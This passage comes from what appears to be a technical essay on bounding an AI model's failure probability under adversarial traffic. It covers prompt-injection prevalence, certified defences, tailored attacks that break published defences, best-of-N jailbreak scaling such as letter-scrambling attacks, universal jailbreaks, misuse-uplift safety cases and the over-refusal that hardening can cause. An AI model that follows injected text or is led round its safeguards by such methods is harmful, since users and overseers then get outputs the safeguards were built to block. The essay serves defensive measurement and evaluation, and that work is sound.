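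This value of h could be too low or too high. A phrase search misses new wording, and assistants do not read random pages. But many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to protect a site's content or identify bots, which may not harm the user. The share also changes over time. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media.

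The mixture model breaks down when hostile text reaches most requests. If an attacker edits one sentence in a help page that the assistant reads before every answer, every input changes. Then h and the total variation distance are both 1, and with t = 1 the bound is useless. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) explains that total variation depends only on whether two items are equal, not on how far apart they are.

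The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, items have to move to turn one population into another. If a slight shift in the instrument adds 0.01 to each of the ten readings from the first section, the total variation distance is 1 but the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. If the clerk's error changes one reading from 12 to 1,012, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the Wasserstein distance is 100. A small ε can therefore describe the clerk's error but not the instrument's shift.

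Pittas and Pensia (2024) note in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* that the usual outlier model leaves most of the data unchanged. In the model they study, an adversary first shifts every data point, with a limit on the average shift, and then replaces a fraction ε of the points. *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) also combines small shifts with outliers.

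A guarantee for an assistant can combine the two kinds of change in the same way. Each benign request x has a worst-case failure probability, which is the highest among all the versions of x that an attacker could produce. If r<sub>alt</sub> is the average of this probability over P, the bound becomes (1 − ε)r<sub>alt</sub> + εs.

The possible versions are harder to define for text than for measurements, because one inserted sentence can completely change what an assistant does. It seems more sensible to define them by source, keeping the customer's own words fixed and allowing the outside text to be anything. If some hostile document works with every request, r<sub>alt</sub> is 1, and the guarantee fails even if every user is benign.

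Measured success rates for hostile text depend heavily on the setting. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed hostile instructions in a page up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the input kept the page's structure. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

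Later models have done better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would still be about 2.3%.

### Replacing arbitrary attacks with a named class

The term εs is large because it allows for any attack. A company can get a smaller bound by naming a class of attacks and measuring the average failure rate on it. If that rate is at most u, the bound becomes (1 − ε)r + εu. This bound holds as long as adversarial users' attacks succeed no more often than the named ones.

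**Certified risk over prompts.** *BEAVER* needs the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) and an automatic check of whether a reply is acceptable. It explores the most probable replies first and keeps upper and lower bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply. A prompt counts as risky if these bounds prove that the model fails on it more than 10% of the time.

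For each task, the test used 300 random combinations of a base request and an adversarial context. With 95% confidence, at least 27% of the combinations in the insecure-code task were risky for every model, and at least 46% were risky for Llama-3.3-70B.

These are lower limits on risk, but a mixed guarantee requires an upper limit. *BEAVER*'s results can be used to calculate one. In the toxicity task, Qwen3-4B's average failure probability over the 300 prompts was between 9.2% and 31.6%. Allowing for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality raises the upper figure to about 39%, so u = 0.39 with 95% confidence. This limit covers only prompts from one bank of attacks and replies of up to 32 tokens, scored by one toxicity classifier.

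Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, study SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the results. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attack text have changed. In tests on two models with 7 billion parameters, they found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters change and does not drop to zero. They assume instead that an attack keeps some small chance of success, ε, after k changes. This ε is unrelated to the adversarial fraction.

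In their worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of attacks of one published type and accepts an attack success rate of 5% after k changes. Their fitted curve gives k = 6, and they conclude that ten copies are typically enough. By their formula, each copy is then harmless with probability at least about 0.93, so at least half of ten independent copies are harmless more than 99.9% of the time.

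That last step needs the 5% limit to hold for every attack prompt, but the curve gives an average over many prompts. Suppose 5% of attack prompts still work after any change to their characters, and the rest always fail after a change. All ten copies of a prompt in that 5% would then succeed, so voting would not help. This would make u 0.05, at least 50 times the value from the formula. The certificate also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the random changes.

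**Certified filters.** Jawad and colleagues bound the share of attacks that a filter misses. An attack must pass the filter to succeed, so if the filter misses at most a fraction α of attacks, we can set u = α even if every missed attack succeeds. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and r = 0.00001, the bound falls from 0.00101 to 0.00011. For a target of δ = 0.0001, the largest tolerable adversarial fraction rises from about 9 to about 90 requests in 100,000.

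The certified limits held on fresh data in every prompt-injection setting where the method found a certifiable set of instructions. The simpler of its two procedures found no such set in 4 of 12 settings. Jawad and colleagues state that the certificate does not cover attackers who adapt.

The filter is the easiest of the three designs to use in a mixed guarantee, because it directly gives an upper limit on successful attacks and does not require access to the model's internal probabilities.

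### When attackers adapt to the defence

All three values of u come from attacks that existed at the time of measurement. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. The original evaluations found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two of the defences, the success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with tailored ones.

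A change of that size invalidates a guarantee. With ε = 0.001 and r = 0.00001, the bound is 0.00002 if u = 0.01 but 0.00096 if the true rate is 0.95. The company would have promised a failure probability 48 times too low, even though it was right about how many attackers it had.

Adaptive testing before release helps, but it can miss attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes successful attacks on 13 published defences against inputs designed to fool a classifier, even though the defences' designers had tried to test them adaptively. A failed attack shows only that one group of testers, with a limited budget, did not find an attack that works.

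The company can at least report which kind of attacker its value of u describes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes attackers who use fixed attacks, attackers who can query the defended system for up to ten rounds, and attackers who reuse material they optimised against another system. Separate rates for these groups would be useful because the groups call for different responses. For example, limiting queries may slow down an attacker who experiments on the company's assistant, but not one who develops attacks on another system.

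There is some evidence that most real attackers are less capable than these researchers. Google, as quoted by Slashdot, found mainly individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks, without the advanced methods in recent research. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their data. But both searches looked for known kinds of attack, so they would tend to miss the most inventive attackers.

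A company can allow for both kinds of attacker by splitting the adversarial fraction. If ε<sub>1</sub> is the share of requests that repeat known attacks and ε<sub>2</sub> is the share that contain anything else adversarial, then

failure probability ≤ (1 − ε)r + ε<sub>1</sub>u + ε<sub>2</sub>s.

Suppose ε = 0.001, 95% of adversarial requests repeat known attacks, for which u = 0.01, and the other 5% are new attacks that always succeed. With r = 0.00001, the bound is about 0.00007, compared with 0.00101 if every attack is assumed to succeed. The new attacks account for almost three-quarters of the smaller bound.

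This seems the most defensible use of a named class, because it counts resistance to common attacks without assuming that every attacker will use them. But the company must now estimate ε<sub>2</sub>, and the attackers in that group are the least likely to appear in its records. Without this second term, u is better described as a measurement of current attacks than as a guarantee about future ones.

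### One combined guarantee or two separate ones

A company can separate benign users from malicious ones, as Jawad and colleagues do, and publish a guarantee for each group. Anthropic similarly runs separate tests of Claude Opus 5 for malicious use and for resistance to hostile text.

Separate guarantees for benign and adversarial users contain more information than a combined failure probability. If 1 request in 1,000 is adversarial, a combined probability of 0.001 could describe an assistant that fails on every adversarial request but never on a benign one, or an assistant that resists every attack but leaks data on about 1 benign request in 1,000. These assistants need different repairs, and their failure probabilities would diverge if attacks became more common. Anyone who has both rates and an estimate of ε can still calculate the combined probability.

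Separate guarantees also make it harder to achieve safety just by refusing requests. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that if refusing is always safe, an assistant that refuses everything is optimal for safety alone. Such an assistant also satisfies a mixed guarantee that counts only data leaks, because it leaks nothing. The guarantee for benign users should therefore limit unnecessary refusals as well as leaks.

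In one of the paper's experiments, training a Qwen model to resist attacks reduced the attack success rate from 15.4% to 7.3% but raised refusals of benign requests from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a Gemma model, the attack success rate fell only from 42.1% to 36.2%, while refusals of benign requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. If nearly all users are benign, these changes might make the assistant worse overall.

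Deciding whether a stricter filter is worth using requires knowing ε, the fraction of requests that are attacks. In one of Jawad and colleagues' tests, a filter certified at α = 0.10 missed 1% of attacks and blocked 22% of benign inputs, while the version certified at α = 0.30 missed 18% of attacks and blocked 11% of benign inputs. Suppose those rates held for a service with 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The stricter filter would stop 17 more attacks a day and block about 11,000 more benign requests. It would be worth using only if a missed attack did more than about 650 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request.

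With 1,000 attacks a day instead, the stricter filter would be worth using once a missed attack did about 64 times as much harm. The two certified error rates would be the same in both cases, so the company could not use them to decide which filter to choose. The company would do best to publish the separate guarantees and base its own decisions on a combined figure that weights harms by severity.

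## From a fraction of users to a number of attacks

For the same group of users, the adversarial fraction ε can be one in a thousand as a share of people and one in six as a share of requests. A company also needs to know how many attacks that fraction amounts to, because for some harms even one successful attack is too many.

### From people to accounts to requests

Suppose a million people use the company's assistant and 1,000 of them are adversarial, so ε is 0.1% of people. Each benign person has one account and each adversarial person has 20. That makes 20,000 adversarial accounts out of 1,019,000, or about 2%. If each adversarial account sends ten times as many requests as a benign account, an adversarial person sends 200 times as many requests as a benign person. The adversarial people then send 200,000 requests for every 999,000 from benign people, which is about 17% of all requests.

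In general, if an adversarial person sends k times as many requests as a benign person on average, then

ε<sub>requests</sub> = kε<sub>people</sub> / (kε<sub>people</sub> + 1 − ε<sub>people</sub>).

The table applies this to a population in which 0.1% of people are adversarial. The last column gives the bound (1 − ε)r + εs for a single request, with r = 0.00001 and s = 1.

| Requests per adversarial person, relative to a benign person (k) | Adversarial fraction of requests | Bound on failure probability |
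|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00101 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.0099 |
| 200 | 17% | 0.167 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.50 |

If a company used the 0.1% of users who are adversarial as the fraction of requests that are adversarial, it would guarantee a bound of 0.00101. If k is 200, the correct bound is about 165 times higher.

Because k is an average, one person can determine it. If 999 of the 1,000 adversarial people each sent as many requests as a benign person, and the last sent 199,001 times as many, k would be 200. A random sample of a few thousand people would probably miss that last person, but even a small random sample of requests would include some of theirs. Distillation campaigns, which copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk, also send many requests from few accounts.

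The choice of unit also affects the benign part of a guarantee. If a benign person sends 100 requests a month, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001. Even if every adversarial person eventually succeeds, at most about 0.2% of people cause a failure during the month, and accidents account for half of that limit. When the bound is per request and k = 200, attacks account for nearly all of it. Requests are the right unit for predicting how many failures the company will have to handle, and people for predicting how many users will cause one.

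### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the average probability that an adversarial request succeeds, which earlier sections called q. A request drawn at random is then a successful attack with probability εp. If N requests are independent, the chance that none of them is a successful attack is (1 − εp)<sup>N</sup>, so

chance of at least one successful attack = 1 − (1 − εp)<sup>N</sup>.

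If a billion users send one request each, ε is one in a million and p is 1%, the company should expect 1,000 attackers and ten successful attacks. The chance that no attack succeeds is about 1 in 22,000. The next table varies the number of attackers.

| Expected attackers among a billion users | Expected successes at p = 1% | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
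| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance of any attack succeeding below 5%, the company could tolerate only about five attackers in a billion users. If every attack succeeded, it could tolerate only about one in 20 billion. A promise of no failures at this scale therefore depends on a value of ε that nobody could estimate from a sample of users.

When the expected number of successes is small, it is close to the chance of at least one, as the first two rows show. The gap widens as the expected number grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It correctly concludes that the model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but a footnote also gives the chance of at least one as approximately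 1. That chance is about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful output.

The formula counts only attacks. With r = 0.00001, a billion benign requests would add about 10,000 accidental failures to the ten successful attacks. For a leak of customer data, the company would have to replace εp with the full failure probability (1 − ε)r + εp. For a harm that only a deliberate user can cause, such as help with building a weapon, r is close to zero and the shorter formula is enough.

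Requests also differ in how likely they are to succeed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of at least one success, when each request's probability p<sub>i</sub> is known, as one minus the product of (1 − p<sub>i</sub>) over all requests i. For the same average probability, this chance is higher when the probabilities are unequal. Two independent requests that each succeed half the time produce at least one success 75% of the time, while one request that always succeeds and one that never does produce a success every time.

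Much of the danger at scale therefore comes from the few most effective queries, which a small test is unlikely to include. To estimate how effective those queries will be, Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour and take the ten highest. On a suitably transformed scale, these probabilities rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers extend the line to a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the most effective of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

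This method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and its simulated attackers do not adapt. It can show a company what a hundred times more of the same attacks would achieve, but not what a different group of attackers would do.

### When an attacker asks again

An attacker who fails can repeat the question and may get a different answer. Angell and colleagues asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions without using a jailbreak. For each question, they first generated a single reply by choosing the most likely next word at every step, then sampled 10,000 random replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions in the single reply, but to 74% at least once in the 10,000 samples. The share rose from 1% to 27% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

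Measuring such small probabilities by brute force takes many samples, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a reply. The estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside tester usually doesn't.

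Even a precise estimate applies only to the exact wording tested. Harmless rewordings of a question changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

A company that wants to know what persistent attackers could achieve needs the attack success rate after N tries, written ASR@N. This is the share of harmful questions on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If every question had the same success rate p, ASR@N would be 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. With p = 1%, that is 63% after 100 tries and 99.996% after 1,000. Real questions differ in success rate, and those on which 100 tries have failed tend to be the harder ones, so ASR@N usually grows more slowly.

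*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents a method called SABER that allows for these differences. It assumes that each question has its own success rate θ per try, and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. A question with success rate θ survives N independent tries with probability (1 − θ)<sup>N</sup>. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

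ASR@N ≈ 1 − CN<sup>−α</sup>, where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. After N tries, the survivors are mostly questions with a success rate below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such questions shrinks in proportion to N<sup>−α</sup>.

A low α means that many questions are almost impossible to answer harmfully, so extra tries help only slowly. At α = 0.16, making ten times as many tries removes only about 31% of the surviving questions, compared with about 90% at α = 0.99. The paper says in one passage that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but its own formula contradicts this.

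To make a prediction, a tester tries each question n times, fits α to the counts of successes, and scales down the share of questions that survived:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)<sup>α</sup>.

An attack that scrambles letters and changes capitals at random had a fitted α of 0.37 on GPT-4.1-mini. If the attack succeeds on 77% of questions within 100 tries, it fails on 23%. Making ten times as many tries multiplies the failure rate by 10<sup>−0.37</sup>, or 0.43. That leaves about 10%, so the predicted success rate after 1,000 tries is 90%. The measured rate was 92.6%.

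The tests covered 159 harmful questions and 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge (the classifier that decides whether a reply is harmful). From 100 tries per question, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline treats each question's observed success rate as its true rate. If all 100 tries on a question fail, it therefore predicts that no later try will succeed, but for many such questions one does.

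The number of tries can also change which attack is more successful. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the letter-scrambling attack succeeded less often on the first try than an attack that adds a machine-generated suffix, but it was ahead by the 15th. A company that tests each attack once could therefore focus on blocking the less dangerous one.

SABER's figures are estimates, not upper limits. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in only 9 of the 12 combinations, and the remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates. If attacks can never succeed on some share of questions, the success rate levels off below 100%, and the method needs an extra parameter for that share. SABER also models an attacker who repeats one technique, so it does not cover someone who learns from each refusal and changes approach.

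### SABER in mixed traffic

The paper extends the method to a stream of N prompts in which each prompt is harmful with probability ε and benign prompts never fail. The results depend on whether attackers spread their attempts over many questions or concentrate them on one.

If each harmful prompt concerns a newly drawn question, the average success rate is θ̄ = α/(α + β). The paper gives the chance of at least one success as 1 − (1 − θ̄)<sup>N</sup>. This formula leaves out the harmful share. A prompt has to be harmful before it can succeed, so the probability per prompt is εθ̄, and the correct expression is

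1 − (1 − εθ̄)<sup>N</sup>,

which is the earlier formula with p = θ̄. For the letter-scrambling attack, β was 2.14, so θ̄ is about 0.15. In 1,000 prompts with ε = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 14%. The printed formula gives practically 100%, and it would do so even with no harmful prompts in the stream. It is right only if N counts harmful prompts alone.

If the attackers all work on a single randomly chosen question, their attempts share one success rate θ. Averaging (1 − εθ)<sup>N</sup> over the Beta distribution gives, when Nε is large,

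chance of at least one success ≈ 1 − C(Nε)<sup>−α</sup>.

This time the paper includes the harmful share. If the harmful prompts all target one question, then with the same α and β, a million prompts of which 0.1% are harmful give attackers about a 90% chance of at least one success. Ten million prompts of which 0.01% are harmful give the same chance, because both streams contain about 1,000 harmful prompts. If the attackers spread those 1,000 attempts over many questions, they could expect about 147 successes and would be almost certain of at least one. Concentrating on one question is less reliable because that question may be one of the hard ones.

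With the first formula corrected, both cases depend on N and ε almost entirely through their product Nε when ε is small. Nε is the expected number of attacks, so an analyst might be able to estimate that number directly, without using the fraction.

### Counting attackers and their effort

The main alternative to a contamination model starts with people who want to cause a particular harm and estimates how much the assistant helps them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define "harmful capability uplift" as the added ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

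*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) converts uplift into expected damage per year. The calculation is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It covers only novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation has seven inputs.

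| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time that novices put into an attempt | Expert judgement |
| p<sub>none</sub>(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| p<sub>pre</sub>(t) | Chance of success after time t with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
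| Q | Requests that a novice makes per unit of time when there are no safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-team test |

For any version of the assistant, the expected damage per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

with t running from zero to infinity. The integral multiplies the chance of success after each length of time by the share of attempts that last that long. Uplift is the damage with the safeguarded assistant minus the damage with no assistant, R<sub>post</sub> − R<sub>none</sub>.

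Safeguards enter the model as a delay. Making r requests takes time r/Q without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) with them, so

p<sub>post</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>pre</sub>(r/Q).

A novice reaches the same chance of success, only later, and some novices run out of patience first.

To estimate the delay, the developer pays red-teamers to extract answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take to get each number of answers. The developer does not ban their accounts during the main test, because bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. It adds the time an attacker would lose to a ban, which a separate team measures by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

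Suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each success causes $100 million in damage. Half the novices give up after one month and half after six. Without the assistant, they succeed 0% of the time after one month and 1% after six. With an unprotected assistant, the rates are 1% and 10%. Evading the safeguards doubles the time an attempt takes, so six months of work gives the same 4% chance of success as three months with an unprotected assistant, and one month gives no chance. Expected damage is then $5 million a year with no assistant, $55 million with an unprotected one and $20 million with a safeguarded one. The safeguarded assistant's uplift over no assistant is $15 million a year.

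The published equation for R<sub>none</sub> does not give this result, because it contains p<sub>pre</sub> instead of p<sub>none</sub>. This is almost certainly a misprint, since Clymer and colleagues define p<sub>none</sub> as the chance of success when no assistant is deployed and describe the baseline as the risk in that situation. Anyone who used the equation as printed would subtract $55 million from $20 million and conclude that the assistant prevents $35 million of damage a year. Because safeguards in this model can only slow novices down, the printed equation could not give a positive uplift for any assistant.

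### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative:

1. Novices cannot cause large-scale harm through this route in less than two weeks.
2. A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires.
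5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, but spend more time evading the safeguards.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing important from more.

Expected damage is the same whether or not attempts are independent, but dependence does affect the chance of several disasters in one year. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is harder to accept, because it implies that the number of attackers is unrelated to how difficult an attack is.

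The effort needed to get past safeguards can be measured, at least partly. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government says the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between the two models.

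Having to search a few hours for a jailbreak might stop someone who is just curious, but the uplift model concerns people prepared to spend weeks or months. If one universal jailbreak unlocks every later answer, several hours of searching add little to a six-month attempt. The search time matters much more if the developer keeps finding and patching jailbreaks, so that the attacker has to search again. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours for this reason. The measurement also comes from expert testers, and novices might need much longer, or no time at all if someone publishes a jailbreak.

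### What happens when a universal jailbreak appears

The full safety case covers the whole deployment. It argues that the assistant could raise risk above a chosen threshold only by helping novices along one route, that the tests overestimate this risk, and that the developer will correct the deployment within a month if risk is heading for the threshold. The developer also promises to maintain the safeguards and keep testing them after launch.

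To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of all safeguards. Novices start attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices still need time to make progress after the safeguards fail.

The simulation also assumes that the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards after the jailbreak, that a novice's progress from then on depends only on their current chance of success and on the assistant, and that the jailbreak does not change how often people start attempts. If publicity about the jailbreak tripled the number of new attempts, the risk would cross the threshold sooner, although the new attackers would also need time to make progress.

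The published pseudo-code for the simulation seems to contain an error that works in the other direction. The code finds the point on the unprotected success curve that matches a novice's progress so far and moves along the curve from there, which already gives the novice's total chance of success. It then adds the earlier progress again. A novice with a 2% chance just before the jailbreak would jump to 4% when the jailbreak appeared, without doing any more work. If the simulation ran this way, it would exaggerate the risk after the jailbreak, and this error alone would make the three-month figure too short.

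Having a month to respond doesn't help when the harm takes only a few days or a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. The developer has to prevent the first successful attack in these cases, and the at-least-one-failure formula gives the small number of attackers this allows.

### When a count serves better than a fraction

A count is better when attackers come from a small group whose size has little to do with the assistant's popularity. If 50 people in the world are seriously attempting a certain attack, the risk depends on those 50 and how much the assistant helps them, however many benign users there are. A count also makes it possible to subtract the harm they could have caused without the assistant, which a mixed guarantee does not do.

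Anthropic applies that comparison with other tools in its 2026 draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could discover it. None of the four scores uses a share of users. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would be severe if it led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but the same output today would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

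A fraction is better than a count for common harms that grow with the user base, such as abusive messages or attempts to obtain undeserved refunds. If many attackers are ordinary customers who see an opportunity, twice as many customers probably means about twice as many attacks, so ε may stay stable while the count grows. A company also needs the fraction to decide how strict a filter should be.

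Both choices still require expert judgement, and the experts seem least sure about the counts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one of the models, on ransomware, nine security experts estimated how AI of various abilities would change these quantities. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the other quantities have no upper limit.

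Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a language model estimate the same quantities in the role of several specialists. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its other estimates were up to 70% lower. The researchers warn against using their exact numbers for decisions.

A contamination model avoids some of these estimates by assuming the worst. Setting s = 1 removes the need for a success curve or a theory of how long attackers persist. The company still has to justify an upper limit on ε, and it needs a maximum for the damage if it wants to bound harm as well as failures. An uplift model requires estimates of the number of attempts, the damage, the time people will spend and the chance of success without AI, and it covers only the routes to harm that the experts thought of. Its result can be lower and more informative than a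 worst-case bound, but it depends more on opinion.

An analyst can check an assumed fraction ε against a direct estimate of the number of attacks. If a company receives a billion requests a month and assumes ε = 0.000001, it expects 1,000 adversarial requests a month. If its security experts believe that 200 people are each making 50 attempts a month, they expect 10,000, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

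### Why neither number stays fixed

Both the number and the fraction of users who attack depend on how hard an attack is. When an attack becomes easier, more people try it, and when it becomes harder, some give up or move to another model. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the safety case, states that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will increase during deployment. Both claims are expectations rather than measurements, but they are plausible because attackers save time and money by choosing easy targets.

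The effect can be much larger than the change in success rates alone. For example, 100 people might be willing to spend a week attacking the assistant, and 2,000 might be willing to spend an hour. At first, an attempt takes a week and succeeds 1% of the time. If each of the 100 people tries once, the company expects one success. Someone then publishes a method that takes an hour and works half the time. If the company updated the success rate but still assumed 100 attackers, it would predict 50 successes, when it should expect 1,000 because 2,000 people are now willing to try.

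A low ε may therefore result from the safeguards. If a company relaxes its filter because it sees few attacks, it is relying on an estimate of how many people attack the assistant under the stronger filter. Each estimate of ε should state which safeguards were in place at the time, and the company should not apply it to weaker ones.

Benign users respond to safeguards too. If a strict filter drives away half the attackers and half the benign users, ε stays the same even though the number of attackers has halved. If it drives away some attackers but a larger share of benign users, ε rises while the number of attackers falls. A company that tracked only ε could conclude that a filter had failed when it had reduced the number of attacks.

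The uplift model captures some of this, because safeguards use up the time that novices are willing to spend. But it keeps the number of attempts, a, fixed however hard an attempt is. With strong safeguards, this probably overstates the risk, since a includes people who would not start. After a jailbreak, it may understate the risk, since a leaves out people who would start only once attempts became easier. The developer could make the assumption conservative by setting a to the number of people who would try if there were no safeguards, though nobody can observe that number while the safeguards work.

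The price of an attack may be easier to track than the number of attackers. In the example safety case, the developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might spend. The developer could tell from a falling price that more people can afford to attack, possibly before they show up in its traffic, but not how many of them there are.

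## Estimating the adversarial fraction from flagged use

A company that serves an AI model to the public often runs a detector (a classifier or a set of rules) to flag suspicious requests. The share of requests it flags is easy to count but can be far from the adversarial fraction ε, because every detector misses some adversarial requests and flags some benign ones. A company that knows the rates of both errors can correct for them.

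### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sensitivity is the share of adversarial requests that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of benign requests that it leaves unflagged. Adversarial requests make up a share ε of all traffic, so correct flags make up ε × sensitivity. Benign requests make up the other 1 − ε, and the detector wrongly flags a share 1 − specificity of them. Adding the two kinds of flag gives

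flag rate = ε × sensitivity + (1 − ε)(1 − specificity).

Solving for ε gives

ε = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in an epidemiology journal in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the flags that would occur if every request were benign. Dividing by the denominator corrects for the adversarial requests that the detector missed. If a detector flags adversarial and benign requests equally often, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. The correction also works for accounts or people, provided that the flag rate and both error rates use the same unit.

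Suppose 0.01% of requests are adversarial, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999. Out of a million requests, 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 80 of them along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign requests. It therefore flags about 0.108% of all requests, and 93% of the flags are false. A company that mistook the flag rate for ε would overestimate the adversarial fraction almost elevenfold. The correction recovers the true value, since (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1)/0.799 is 0.0001.

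### Why specificity matters so much

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The table shows what the company would conclude from the same flag rate if it misjudged one of those error rates.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated adversarial fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true value) | 0.999 (true value) | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.00011 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.00009 |
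| 0.8 | 0.9989 | Below zero, so reported as 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9991 | 0.00023 |

Misjudging sensitivity by 0.1 changes the estimate by less than 15%, but misjudging specificity by 0.0001, a thousandth as much, either moves the estimate to zero or more than doubles it. If the company used an estimate of zero in a mixed guarantee, with a benign failure rate of 0.00001 and a worst input that always succeeds, it would promise a failure probability of 0.00001 when the correct bound is 0.00011.

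To measure specificity, someone has to check benign requests and count how many the detector flags. By the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 launch tests, the company needs about 30,000 checked benign requests, with none flagged, to be 95% confident that specificity is at least 0.9999.

That is the best case, but the detector in the example does make errors. It would falsely flag about 30 of 30,000 benign requests, give or take 11, which leaves its specificity uncertain by about 0.00036 in either direction. Estimating specificity to within 0.0001 would take about 380,000 requests checked to be benign.

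Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

[Var(flag rate) + ε² Var(sensitivity) + (1 − ε)² Var(specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

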